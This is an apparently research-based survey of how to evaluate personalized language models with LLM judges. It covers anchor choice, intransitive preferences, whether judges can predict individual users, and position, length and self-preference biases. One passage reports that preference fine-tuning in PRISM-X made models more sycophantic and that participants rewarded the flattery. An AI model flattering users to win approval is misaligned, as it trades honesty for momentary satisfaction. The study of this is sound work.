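The most detailed evidence on comparators comes from outside personalization. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks that rank many models by their results against a single opponent, called the anchor. The study used the answers of 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which include programming, mathematics and creative writing. Five open models (DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3) each judged every pair of models on every prompt, producing 866,250 verdicts.

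Don-Yehiya and colleagues used these verdicts to work out the ranking that each of the 22 models would have produced as the anchor. They compared each one with the ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The choice of anchor made a large difference. With the smaller GPT-OSS model as judge, agreement with the human ranking was about 0.50 for the best anchor and 0.20 for the worst. This means that about 75% of pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking with the best anchor, and 60% with the worst. For the other judges, agreement mostly differed by around 0.2 between the best and worst anchors. The choice of judge mattered about as much. When the judges compared all pairs, their agreement with the human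 ranking ranged from 0.33 to 0.51.

The agreement was highest when the anchor ranked near the middle of the models and fell toward the top and bottom. The worst anchor was usually OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models in DeepSeek-V3's ranking. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and prompts on which all the others lose are little help in ranking those models. The pattern also appeared in a smaller test on AlpacaEval, where the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, a weak open model from 2023.

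To measure the waste, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted, for each pair of models, the prompts on which the two got different verdicts against the anchor. A narrow loss and a clear loss counted as different. On average, 45% of prompts were informative in this sense with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. They calculated that a benchmark needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one model is slightly better than another, meaning that it does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard has 750, too few to detect such a small difference even with the best anchor.

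Their main advice is to avoid a shared anchor where possible:

- If there is a natural opponent, such as the existing method that a new one modifies, compare with that and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- With up to three models, compare every pair. For three models this takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside anchor.
- With four or more, compare only the pairs that matter, unless the aim is a full ranking.
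- For a full ranking, pick an anchor from the middle of the field, check it on a small sample, and report how many prompts were informative.

With only ten prompts and as few as three models, the check predicted fairly well which anchors would be informative on the full benchmark. The strongest and weakest models were consistently among the least informative anchors.

Most personalization papers test one new method, and the natural comparison is the same model without the user's information, so they don't need a separate model of middling quality. The advice about anchors applies when a benchmark ranks many personalized systems. Such a benchmark should check its anchor separately for different groups of users, because a model that gives middling answers for one user can give very poor ones for another.

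### Why two win rates do not rank two candidates

Papers often test two methods against the same comparator and treat the one with the higher win rate as better. This assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats C and C beats B, then A beats B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which language-model judges broke this rule. They expect such violations to matter less when a benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts. In their data, rankings from a single comparator agreed well with rankings from all pairs, with a tau of about 0.9 for most judges.

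With personalized answers, cycles can arise even if every verdict is correct. Suppose that three equally large groups of users rank candidates A and B and comparator C as follows:

| Group | Favorite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Against C, A wins only with group 1, a win rate of 33%, while B wins with groups 1 and 2, a win rate of 67%. B looks twice as good as A, but groups 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, so A would win a direct comparison by 67% to 33%. Each group's preferences are consistent. The cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, appears only when the evaluator adds up the groups' votes, so more prompts or a better judge would not remove it.

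PRISM's participants wrote instructions for an AI model, which are a realistic way of telling it a user's preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues found that answers based on these instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalized answers, while PReF won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. They conclude that PReF has a clear advantage, but these figures do not compare PReF directly with the instructions.

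The test may also have favored PReF because it relied on simulated preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several users' opinions on the same answers, which PRISM does not provide, so they had language models supply the missing preferences. PReF could learn what the simulated users liked, while the instructions came from the real users.

A gap of 15 to 18 points probably means PReF was better by this judge's standards. When the gap is only a few points, the evaluator should compare the two candidates directly. This requires one extra set of verdicts, since both sets of answers already exist.

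### When a comparator gets old

A fixed comparator makes results from different months comparable, but it gradually stops being informative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that whether an anchor is mediocre depends on the models being ranked, so a benchmark needs a stronger anchor as those models improve. GPT-4o's default answer was hard for a personalized system to beat in 2025, but a candidate built on a current model might beat it most of the time without using any information about the user.

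Win rates against a new comparator can't be compared directly with earlier results. The evaluator can relate the two by running a few of the same candidates against both the old and the new comparator. Saving the comparator's answers also helps, because a company may change or withdraw the model behind a given name. An unpersonalized baseline goes out of date much more slowly, since the evaluator rebuilds it from the same model as each new candidate.

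### Which comparator to use

The comparison model should differ from the candidate only in what the evaluator wants to test. To show that user information helps, the evaluator should compare the candidate with the same model, with the same training and settings, but without that information. If the candidate also learned from users' choices, the evaluator should add a second comparison with a model trained on everyone's choices. To show that a method is worth the extra effort, the evaluator should compare it with the same model given a short written statement of the user's preferences. A stronger model's default answer is a suitable comparison for claims about a finished product, provided users could choose that model today.

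A pilot with a few dozen prompts will show whether the win rate is already above 90% or below 10%. A win rate that extreme is still enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the information helps at all, but not to determine which of several methods uses it best. For that, the evaluator should compare the leading methods with each other.

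## Whether a judging model can predict what a particular user prefers

A personalized win rate depends on how well the judge predicts the user's choice from the user's profile, whichever comparison answer is used. To test this, researchers take pairs of answers that a user has already compared, hide the user's choice and count how often the judge picks the same answer. Guessing gives 50% agreement. Researchers also need to run the test without the profile, because a judge can do much better than guessing by picking the answer that most people would like.

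### The first systematic test

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran what seems to be the first systematic test of whether a judging model can predict a particular user's preferences. They gave four models profiles of real people and asked for predictions on four datasets. The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | With profile | Without profile |
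|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two texts the user wrote | 94.6% | – |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot answers the user scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two options the user picked in a US opinion survey | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which of two reactions to a news article the user wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

Only the PRISM task resembles a personalized win rate. The high score on Personal Reddit is little evidence that a model can predict taste, because the texts contain direct clues to the facts in the profile. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school reveals their age.

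On PRISM, GPT-4 agreed with the user on 72.8% of pairs when given a profile of the user, but the judge reached 68.5% without one. The paper attributes this comparison to Command R+, a Cohere model, although the figures with a profile are GPT-4's. The profile adds about four points whichever model's figure you use. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two answers was often so much better that the user's identity hardly mattered. They had also removed pairs that the user scored within ten points of each other, which left the easier cases.

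They attribute the small gain to "persona sparsity", meaning that the profile lacks the facts needed to predict the user's preference. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor does not help to predict their favorite drink. The PRISM profiles in this test held nine demographic facts and nothing that participants had written about their values or the behavior they wanted from a chatbot. When GPT-4 received only the user's religion, it agreed with 723 of 995 choices (72.7%), the same rate as with the full profile. On OpinionQA, where the full profile included political party and ideology, providing only religion lowered agreement from 63% to 59%.

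Dong and colleagues had three crowdworkers predict the answer in each of 300 OpinionQA cases from the same profile GPT-4 was given. Their majority answer was right in 63.3% of cases, and GPT-4 was right in 62.3%. A stronger model might do somewhat better with such a profile, but the similar scores suggest that information missing from the profiles was the main limit on accuracy.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

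If a profile is uninformative for some questions, the judge could flag those cases and the evaluator could drop them. Dong and colleagues asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and used 80 as the threshold for a confident verdict. These are the results on PRISM:

| Judge | Share of confident verdicts | Agreement when confident | Agreement otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 90% | 70% |
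| Command R+ | 15% | 89% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 67% | 60% |

GPT-4 was confident about 120 of 991 pairs and right about 108 of those. An evaluator who kept only the confident verdicts would gain 17 points of accuracy but lose 88% of the comparisons. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's confident verdicts were 80% accurate but covered only 16% of the cases. On Empathic Conversations, it was confident about only four of 506 cases. The same confidence threshold also isn't comparable across models, since Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 were confident about most pairs and often wrong.

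The filter has a more serious problem when the aim is to measure personalization. GPT-4 was given only the user's religion, yet it was confident about 92 PRISM pairs and right about 81 of them. Its confidence must have come mostly from one answer being better for almost anyone. Filtering by confidence therefore keeps the comparisons that depend on general quality and drops many that depend on the user's taste.

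The confidence filter worked as intended on OpinionQA. GPT-4's confident verdicts fell from 480 to 10 when it received only the respondent's religion, so its confidence did depend on the profile. Neither option in an opinion survey is better than the other, so the judge can rely only on the profile. Chatbot answers usually differ in quality as well as taste, so an evaluator who filters by confidence should also run the judge without the profile and see which verdicts stay confident. The evaluator should report the win rate on the remaining cases together with the share of cases kept and the win rate on all cases.

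### Learning from the user's own verdicts

Comparisons that the user has already judged are a richer source. *SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns these verdicts into written preferences without training the judge. For each of ten verdicts the user has given in a subject such as coding or translation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explains why the user might have preferred the chosen answer.

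The judge then decides all ten comparisons again under each statement. The method tries every combination of statements, takes a majority vote within each and keeps the combination whose votes best match the user's choices. Ten statements give 1,023 combinations. For a new pair of answers, the judge gives a verdict under each kept statement, and the majority decides.

Three annotators each judged the same 1,000 pairs of answers across eight subjects. The method raised agreement with them for all four judges tested, by an average of 7.4 points. Qwen3 14B agreed most often, rising from 66.9% to 72.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 60.3% to 67.9%. GPT-4o reached 64.0% without any information about the annotator. Giving a small model a few dozen of the user's verdicts can therefore improve agreement more than switching to a much larger model.

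It is less clear that the gain comes from learning about the individual. The method adds a description of a good answer and voting, both of which the judges without it lacked and both of which could improve verdicts for any user. The method also scored 90.6% on RewardBench, a test of general preferences with no individual users, where GPT-4o scored 84.6%. Giving the judge one annotator's statements and testing it on another annotator's choices would show how much of the gain is specific to the individual, and the shared set of 1,000 pairs makes this easy.

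The gains by subject don't settle the question either, because they differ between models. Qwen3 14B gained 23 points on translation and none on mathematics, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3 points on translation and 12 on mathematics. The Qwen3 result would make sense if taste matters less where there is a right answer, but the Llama result doesn't fit that explanation. Three annotators are also too few to show how accuracy varies from one user to another.

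### What PRISM participants chose for themselves

The most direct evidence comes from PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues ran the same experiment with real people and with simulated versions of them. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model after ordinary DPO on all PRISM participants' choices.
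- **Personalized fine-tuning:** the same model after P-DPO, with a learned representation of each participant built from ten shared components.
- **Prompting:** an unchanged Llama model with text about the participant in its prompt. Participants got either the 8B or the 70B version, with either their demographics alone or a fuller profile that included their stated preferences and a summary of their past choices.

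Each participant held four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from four models side by side in random positions and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average length of first answer |
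|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from training on people's choices in general. The log-odds of a first choice were only 0.113 higher for personalized than for pooled fine-tuning, which corresponds to the personalized model winning about 53% of comparisons with the pooled one. This difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). After the full conversations, the personalized model won 51% of these comparisons (95% confidence interval 49–53%). It also scored 1.5 points higher on the 100-point rating scale, a small but statistically significant difference.

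Technical faults could easily have distorted this result. The pooled model failed more often than the others to produce an answer, and participants marked it down when this happened. Without a correction for failed answers, the gap in first choices would have been nearly twice as large. Evaluators comparing live models should record such failures separately from losses.

Every additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that the pooled model no longer led the base model in first choices, while the personalized model kept a small lead. The adjustment may go too far, because participants liked specific answers best, and an answer needs space to be specific. Length does not explain the gap between the two fine-tuned models, whose first answers were equally long on average.

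Short answers also explain much of prompting's poor result, since it no longer trailed in first choices after the same adjustment. Kirk and colleagues point out that they used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, so prompting may still work well with stronger models. Outdated preferences are an unlikely explanation, as 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still applied.

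Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree) and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings for both. With length and other traits held constant, each additional point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher. A judge that predicted users perfectly would therefore favor flattery too. A win rate measures what people choose in the moment, which may differ from what is good for them over months of use.

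### How well GPT-4o stood in for the participants

For the simulated part, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and stated preferences, but not their past choices. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. They compared GPT-4o's rankings with the participants' rankings in 1,855 cases where no model had failed.

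| Source of the ranking | Picks the participant's favorite of four | Puts a pair of models in the participant's order | Correlation with the models' human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | – |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% | 0.99 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% | – |

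(The paper gives agreement on pairs as Kendall's tau. The percentages here are the equivalent shares of pairs in the same order.)

The last row measures people's consistency by comparing their ratings with the ranking they had just made of the same conversations. Because they gave both within a few minutes, their consistency is probably higher than it would have been if they had judged the conversations again a month later. Their behavior agreed even less with what they reported, since the model a participant wrote to first or most was their stated favorite in only 30–39% of cases.

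Even so, GPT-4o fell far short. Its 61% on pairs is also well below the 73% that GPT-4 reached on the original PRISM answers in Dong and colleagues' test. The tests differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that the PRISM-X pairs were harder to judge. The original answers came from 21 models of very different quality, and Dong and colleagues dropped the close calls. PRISM-X used four closely related models and counted every close call. Most personalization experiments also compare similar models, so 61% is probably the better guide to how a judge will do in them.

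The correlations look much better, but each is calculated from only four models, three of which had clearly different human results. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it reversed the top two, putting pooled fine-tuning ahead of personalized fine-tuning. When it held its own conversations, it ranked all four correctly. So the version with more accurate individual verdicts got the most important comparison for personalization wrong, although the human gap was so small that either order could have come up by chance.

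GPT-4o favored longer answers, sycophancy and specific detail about as strongly as the participants did, but its rankings depended far more on position. Participants ranked the model in the first position best 24% of the time and the one in the last position 29% of the time. GPT-4o's figures were 34% and 15% when it read the participants' conversations, and 45% and 7% after its own conversations. Because the order was random, this bias didn't favor any one model overall, but it still made many individual verdicts wrong.

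Simulating the user's side of the conversation added errors. GPT-4o wrote polished messages that often repeated details of the profile, while real participants wrote tersely and made mistakes. It also chose safe topics such as remote work, whereas participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Starting the simulation with the participant's actual opening message did not noticeably improve GPT-4o's accuracy.

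The candidate models also gave more opinionated and more flattering answers to simulated users than to people. Flattery from the user led to more flattery from the model in conversations with people, but to less in conversations with simulated users. An evaluator who has real prompts or transcripts should have the judge read those instead of inventing new ones.

### How errors on individuals cancel out

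A judge can be wrong about most people and still get the win rate exactly right. Suppose that ten users compare models A and B:

| Users | Their choice | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | A |
| 4, 5, 6 | A | B |
| 7, 8, 9 | B | A |
| 10 | B | B |

Of ten users, six prefer A. The judge also gives A six wins, so both win rates are 60%, but it is right about only four of the users. It misses three who prefer A and wrongly counts three others as preferring A.

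Errors don't always balance like this. If a judge were right 61% of the time whichever model the user preferred, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 52%, and all the models would look more alike than they are. In PRISM-X, however, the scores from GPT-4o's rankings were about as far apart as the human scores. This is probably because its rankings reflected the participants' average tastes, such as their liking for long and specific answers, but captured little of how one participant differed from another.

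A judge that knows only the tastes people share can still rank models that differ in ways most people care about. In *SenseJudge*, for example, judges that agreed with individual annotators on roughly 70% of pairs ranked five models, from DeepSeek-R1 down to GPT-3.5, in the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters.

Personalization is a harder case because its benefit lies in the differences between users. Suppose a candidate gives each of ten users the kind of answer they like, and a comparator gives each of them the opposite kind. The true win rate is 100%, so every judging error lowers the measured rate. A judge that is right about six of the ten users would give a win rate of 60%, and one that can't distinguish the users' tastes would give about 50%. The judge's errors could then lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that personalization had failed.

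### Why the 2024 judge found a wider gap

In the 2024 test of P-DPO on PRISM, GPT-4o gave the version closest to the PRISM-X model a win rate of 61.8% against ordinary DPO, compared with 51–53% from the participants themselves. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o exaggerated the benefit, but the two experiments differed in other ways:

| | 2024 test | PRISM-X |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
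| Text about the user | Given to both models | Given to neither fine-tuned model |
| Users | 20, half of them new to the model | 530, all with earlier choices in PRISM |
| Prompts | Turns from the 2023 conversations | New conversations in 2025 |
| Judge | GPT-4o with the user's profile and past choices | The users themselves |
| Ties | Counted as a win for both sides | Not possible when choosing a favorite |

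The tie rule alone could explain much of the gap. Giving ties half credit would lower the 61.8% to 56.8% if 10% of the 2024 comparisons were ties, and to 51.8% if 20% were. But Dong and colleagues report that their judges rarely chose a tie when allowed to, so the true adjustment may be small. Chance could explain the rest of the gap, because the 61.8% comes from only 76 comparisons. Even if these were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 51% to 73%, which includes the PRISM-X result.

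The difference in users should instead have given P-DPO a larger advantage in PRISM-X, because it had learned about all the PRISM-X participants but only half of the 2024 users. But tastes or topics may have changed in two years, and a representation learned from a few conversations in 2023 might fit new conversations less well.

GPT-4o does not seem to favor P-DPO in general, since it slightly preferred the pooled model on the PRISM-X conversations. The past choices in its 2024 prompt may have made it a better judge, or may have led it to prefer answers that resembled those choices. To tell which, someone would have to run the 2024 judge, with its full prompt, on the PRISM-X conversations and compare its verdicts with the participants' own.

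The human result is the better estimate of what P-DPO adds for real users, because it comes from far more people and doesn't assume that a judging model can predict their preferences. The 2024 result is still useful as a sign that P-DPO was worth testing on people.

### Which uses the evidence supports

A personalized judge is good enough to screen out weak versions before paying for a human study. An evaluator can use it to predict which of several systems most users will probably like best, as long as the systems differ clearly and the prompts come from real people.

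The evidence does not support using the judging model to decide what a particular user prefers. When GPT-4o had to pick a participant's favorite out of four models, it was wrong more than half the time. Win rates for single users, and counts of how many users prefer a model, therefore need judgments from the users. A difference of a few points between personalized and pooled training also needs users' judgments, because the judging model's errors can be larger than the effect.

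For anything between these cases, the evaluator should test the judge on verdicts that the same users have given. The test pairs should be as close in quality as those in the evaluation, because easy pairs make any judge look accurate. Running the judge with and without the user profile shows how much the profile improves agreement with the users' verdicts. If agreement hardly changes, the judge is measuring general quality, and the evaluator should not present its win rate as evidence of personalization.

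This test is also the best way to decide whether to use a newer judge. The judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model may draw better conclusions from a user's past choices. A profile containing only age, country and religion would still give it little information, so collecting a few dozen verdicts from each user would probably help more than collecting more demographic data.

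## How answer order, length and model family change the verdict

A judging model that predicts a user's tastes well can still favor an answer because it came first, is longer or came from a related model. A better user profile doesn't remove these biases, and each can easily exceed the few points that separated personalized from pooled training in PRISM-X.

### One hundred pairs in two orders

Suppose a judge compares a candidate's answer with a comparator's on each of 100 prompts, once in each order. On 60 prompts it picks the same answer in both orders, choosing the candidate's on 36 and the comparator's on 24. On the other 40 it picks whichever answer comes first.

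| Procedure | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|
| Candidate always first | 76% |
| Candidate always second | 36% |
| Both orders, averaged | 56% |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs dropped | 60% |

Averaging the two orders counts each of the 40 inconsistent pairs as a tie, worth half a win to the candidate. Dropping those pairs assumes the candidate would do as well on them as on the rest.

That assumption is doubtful. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them, and found position bias mostly on pairs that were close in difficulty. Dropping inconsistent pairs therefore removes mainly close calls, so the 60% applies to pairs with a clear difference. The 56% average is the better headline figure, provided the evaluator also reports the 36 wins, 24 losses and 40 inconsistent pairs.

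Judging both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. An alternative that avoids the extra calls is to put each pair in random order and ask once. This also gives 56% on average, but chance then decides 40 of the verdicts, which typically moves the result by about three points in either direction. Asking the same judge again in the same order doesn't help, because a biased judge can give the same biased verdict each time.

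### How often order decides

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles and had to choose a winner. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Other tasks give similar or worse results. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. For long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 79% of pairs in one dataset.

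The largest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations with human verdicts. It used a different measure, the distance between one half and the share of verdicts for the first answer. The judge in the example above would score 0.20, because it picks the first answer in 140 of 200 verdicts. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. Newer and larger models generally did better, but not always.

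A judge can have a position-bias score near zero and still be affected by answer order. If it favored the first answer on 20 pairs and the second on another 20, the two would cancel out to a score of zero, but 40 verdicts would still depend on order. The win rate would be right on average, but noisier than it looks. Evaluators should report the share of pairs whose verdict changes with order as well as the direction of the bias.

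The direction of the order bias also varies. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o favored the models it saw first. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders only once. The same model had a mild bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, so a judge's bias on one task is weak evidence of its bias on another.

Prompt layout also seems to matter. Zarei and colleagues put the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favor the summary next to the article. The placement of the user profile in a personalized prompt might have a similar effect, which an evaluator could test by moving it.

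Order disagreement also fell, by 44–65% in all eight combinations, when the judge could answer "equal" and assessed each criterion before deciding. This doesn't show that the judge became more accurate, since a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent. The changes also produce more ties, which makes the tie rule more important.

Position bias is a particular concern when the comparison answer comes from the unpersonalized baseline, because many pairs will be close calls. Both answers come from the same model and are often similar in quality.

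### What published studies do about order

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns preferences while the data stay on users' devices. A GPT model compares answers from the model before and after fine-tuning, and the win rate is the percentage of cases in which it prefers the fine-tuned model's answer. The paper labels that answer "RESPONSE A", which comes first in the judge's prompt. It doesn't mention swapping or randomizing the order, although the code may do so.

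If the answers were always shown in the same order, the win rates could be too high or too low. Koo and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the default judge, and in *BayesJudge* that model favored the second answer about ten times as often as the first. The ranking of methods is more reliable than the percentages, because every method's answers would have appeared in the same position. For example, with ten users' devices and the smaller of two models, the new method won 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and an ordinary federated version of DPO won 48%. It is reasonable to conclude that the new method did better, but not safe to conclude from the 48% that ordinary training made the model less helpful.

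Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, judge every pair in both orders and discard those with conflicting verdicts. Their win rate is

wins / (all pairs − discarded pairs)

with ties left in the denominator. In the example of 100 pairs, this gives 36/60, or 60%. The procedure removes the advantage of appearing first, but each model's win rate then covers a different set of prompts. Two models with the same 60% could have lost 5% and 50% of their pairs along the way, so the number of discarded pairs belongs next to the win rate.

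Another option is to let the judge's confidence settle conflicts. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of "vibe-testing", the informal way people try out models on their own tasks. When they recalculated their results with conflicts counted as ties, most win rates changed little. But in one comparison between two similar Qwen models, the larger model's share of wins fell from 53% to 42%, while ties rose from 4% to 20%. With half credit for ties, its score falls only from 55% to 52%, so much of the apparent change comes from how ties are scored.

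### Length

A longer answer usually covers more points, and people often reward that, so a judge may treat length as a sign of quality. When Zarei and colleagues let the models choose the length of their summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.25.

Norman and colleagues found almost no such effect. On MT-Bench, the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Zarei and colleagues also used two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, so better judges alone are unlikely to explain the difference. It may come from the tasks, because a longer summary of an article can include more of its facts, while a longer answer to a mathematics question is not necessarily better. Neither correlation measures bias alone, since longer answers may deserve to win.

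Evaluators should count how often the judge prefers the longer answer on their own task and, if possible, how often users do. A judge is biased toward length only if it favors longer answers more than users do. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o's preference for longer answers roughly matched the participants'.

The most direct remedy is to make the answers equally long, but asking the model for a word count is not enough. Zarei and colleagues wanted summaries within 10% of a target length, and between 7% and 60% of first drafts met that requirement, depending on the model. They had a program count the words and send the model the difference from the target until the summary was within range, for up to 100 attempts. Only four of 800 summaries reached that limit. The longer summary then won 57% of decided comparisons, down from 74%.

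### How a length-controlled win rate works

The alternative is to leave the answers alone and correct for length afterward. The benchmark AlpacaEval popularized this approach, which has three steps:

1. **Measure.** For each comparison, record whether the candidate won and how much longer or shorter its answer was. Limit the influence of extreme differences.
2. **Fit.** Use logistic regression to estimate how the odds of winning depend on length: log-odds of a win = a + b × length difference. AlpacaEval's version also allows for the difficulty of each prompt.
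3. **Predict.** Set the length difference to zero, calculate the probability of a win for each prompt and average the results.

Suppose the candidate's answer is longer in 80 comparisons, of which it wins 56 (70%), and shorter by the same amount in 20, of which it wins 9 (45%). Its raw win rate is 65%. The log-odds of winning are 0.85 when it is longer and −0.20 when it is shorter. Their midpoint, 0.32, corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 58%.

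The length correction needs no further calls to the judge, but it relies on having some comparisons where the candidate's answer is shorter than the other answer or about as long. If the candidate's answers are always much longer, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation. Like the length adjustment in PRISM-X, the correction also removes credit for useful content that made an answer longer.

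### When the user wants a long answer

In personalized evaluation, a user may have asked for answers of a certain length. Suppose every user in a test wants detailed answers, and the candidate wins 90% of comparisons when its answer is much longer than the baseline's but 50% when the lengths are equal. Its length-controlled win rate is 50%, the same as if personalization had achieved nothing, even though the model gave many users the detail they wanted.

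Now suppose half the users want long answers and half want short ones. The candidate adapts to both groups and wins 90% of comparisons with each. Because it wins as often with shorter answers as with longer ones, the regression's estimate of the overall length effect is zero, and the length-controlled win rate stays at 90%. The correction can therefore remove all of the benefit of adapting length or none of it, depending on the mix of users.

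Forcing all answers to the same length has a similar drawback, because it prevents the candidate from adapting in this way, but it makes sense when length is not part of the question. For example, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) studied whether information about users makes models more validating and deferential. The study put the answers in random order and required them to be similar in length.

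For a general win rate, a better solution is to add a second baseline that matches the candidate only in length. The evaluator gives the unpersonalized model the word count of the candidate's answer as a target and no other information about the user. If the candidate beats the ordinary baseline 70% of the time and the length-matched baseline 55% of the time, most of its advantage came from length. The evaluator can report both win rates and let readers decide whether choosing the right length counts as personalization. This requires one more set of answers and verdicts.

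The test doesn't show whether the judge overvalues length. To check that, the evaluator can test whether, for users who asked for short answers, the judge picks the longer answer more often than those users do.

### Self-preference or a better answer

A judge model that often picks its own answers may do so because they are better. To detect self-preference, the evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts on those answers with another judge's.

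Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and judge all the answers. The models' scores for themselves ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher, in relative terms, than the average from the other judges. GLM-4-Flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, against an average of 18%, while GPT-4o gave itself 26%, against 42%. Seven of the ten models rated themselves above the average and three below, and the mean difference was only about three points. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference when GPT-OSS-120B judged its own summaries alongside those of other models.

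Self-preference differs from judge to judge, so evaluators shouldn't subtract a standard amount for it. Comparing a judge with other judges is also an imperfect way to measure it, because a model that disagrees with the majority about its own answers may be right. Verdicts from users would show whether it is.

The vibe-testing study shows that the effect is hard to identify when the verdict depends on the user. Itzhak and colleagues described four imaginary programmers, from a beginning student to an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 rewrote coding problems as each might ask for help. Three judges, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 14B, then compared the models' answers from each programmer's point of view, except that an answer that passed the tests automatically beat one that failed.

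When GPT-5.1 competed with GPT-OSS-20B on the rewritten problems, its win rate was 58% for the advanced developer and 43% for the AI researcher. Excluding the two competitors' votes left Qwen3 14B as the only judge, and the win rates fell to 40% and 20%. The drop could reflect strong self-preference by GPT-5.1, but it could equally reflect GPT-OSS-20B's votes for GPT-5.1 or an unusual judgment by Qwen.

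The match between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o is a cleaner test, because only GPT-5.1 was both judge and competitor. If the three judges' votes count equally, the published win rates with and without GPT-5.1 imply roughly what it decided on its own:

| Imaginary user | Original problems: GPT-5.1's verdict on itself | Original problems: other judges | Rewritten problems: GPT-5.1's verdict on itself | Rewritten problems: other judges |
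|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 14% | 96% | 93% |
| Intermediate | 6% | 21% | 79% | 76% |
| AI researcher | 69% | 60% | 99% | 96% |
| Advanced developer | 90% | 87% | 96% | 75% |

The 21-point gap for the advanced developer on rewritten problems fits self-preference. But on the original problems, GPT-5.1 judged its own answers more harshly than the other judges did for the two less experienced users. Those answers were often brief, which suits an expert better than a beginner. GPT-5.1 may instead have given more weight to the user description than the other judges did. If so, removing it from the panel would remove the judge that personalized most.

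Human verdicts don't yet show which of these explanations is right. Six graduate students agreed with the judges on 89% of comparisons for the original problems, but Itzhak and colleagues call the results for the rewritten problems inconclusive.

### When the judge's family supplied the test material

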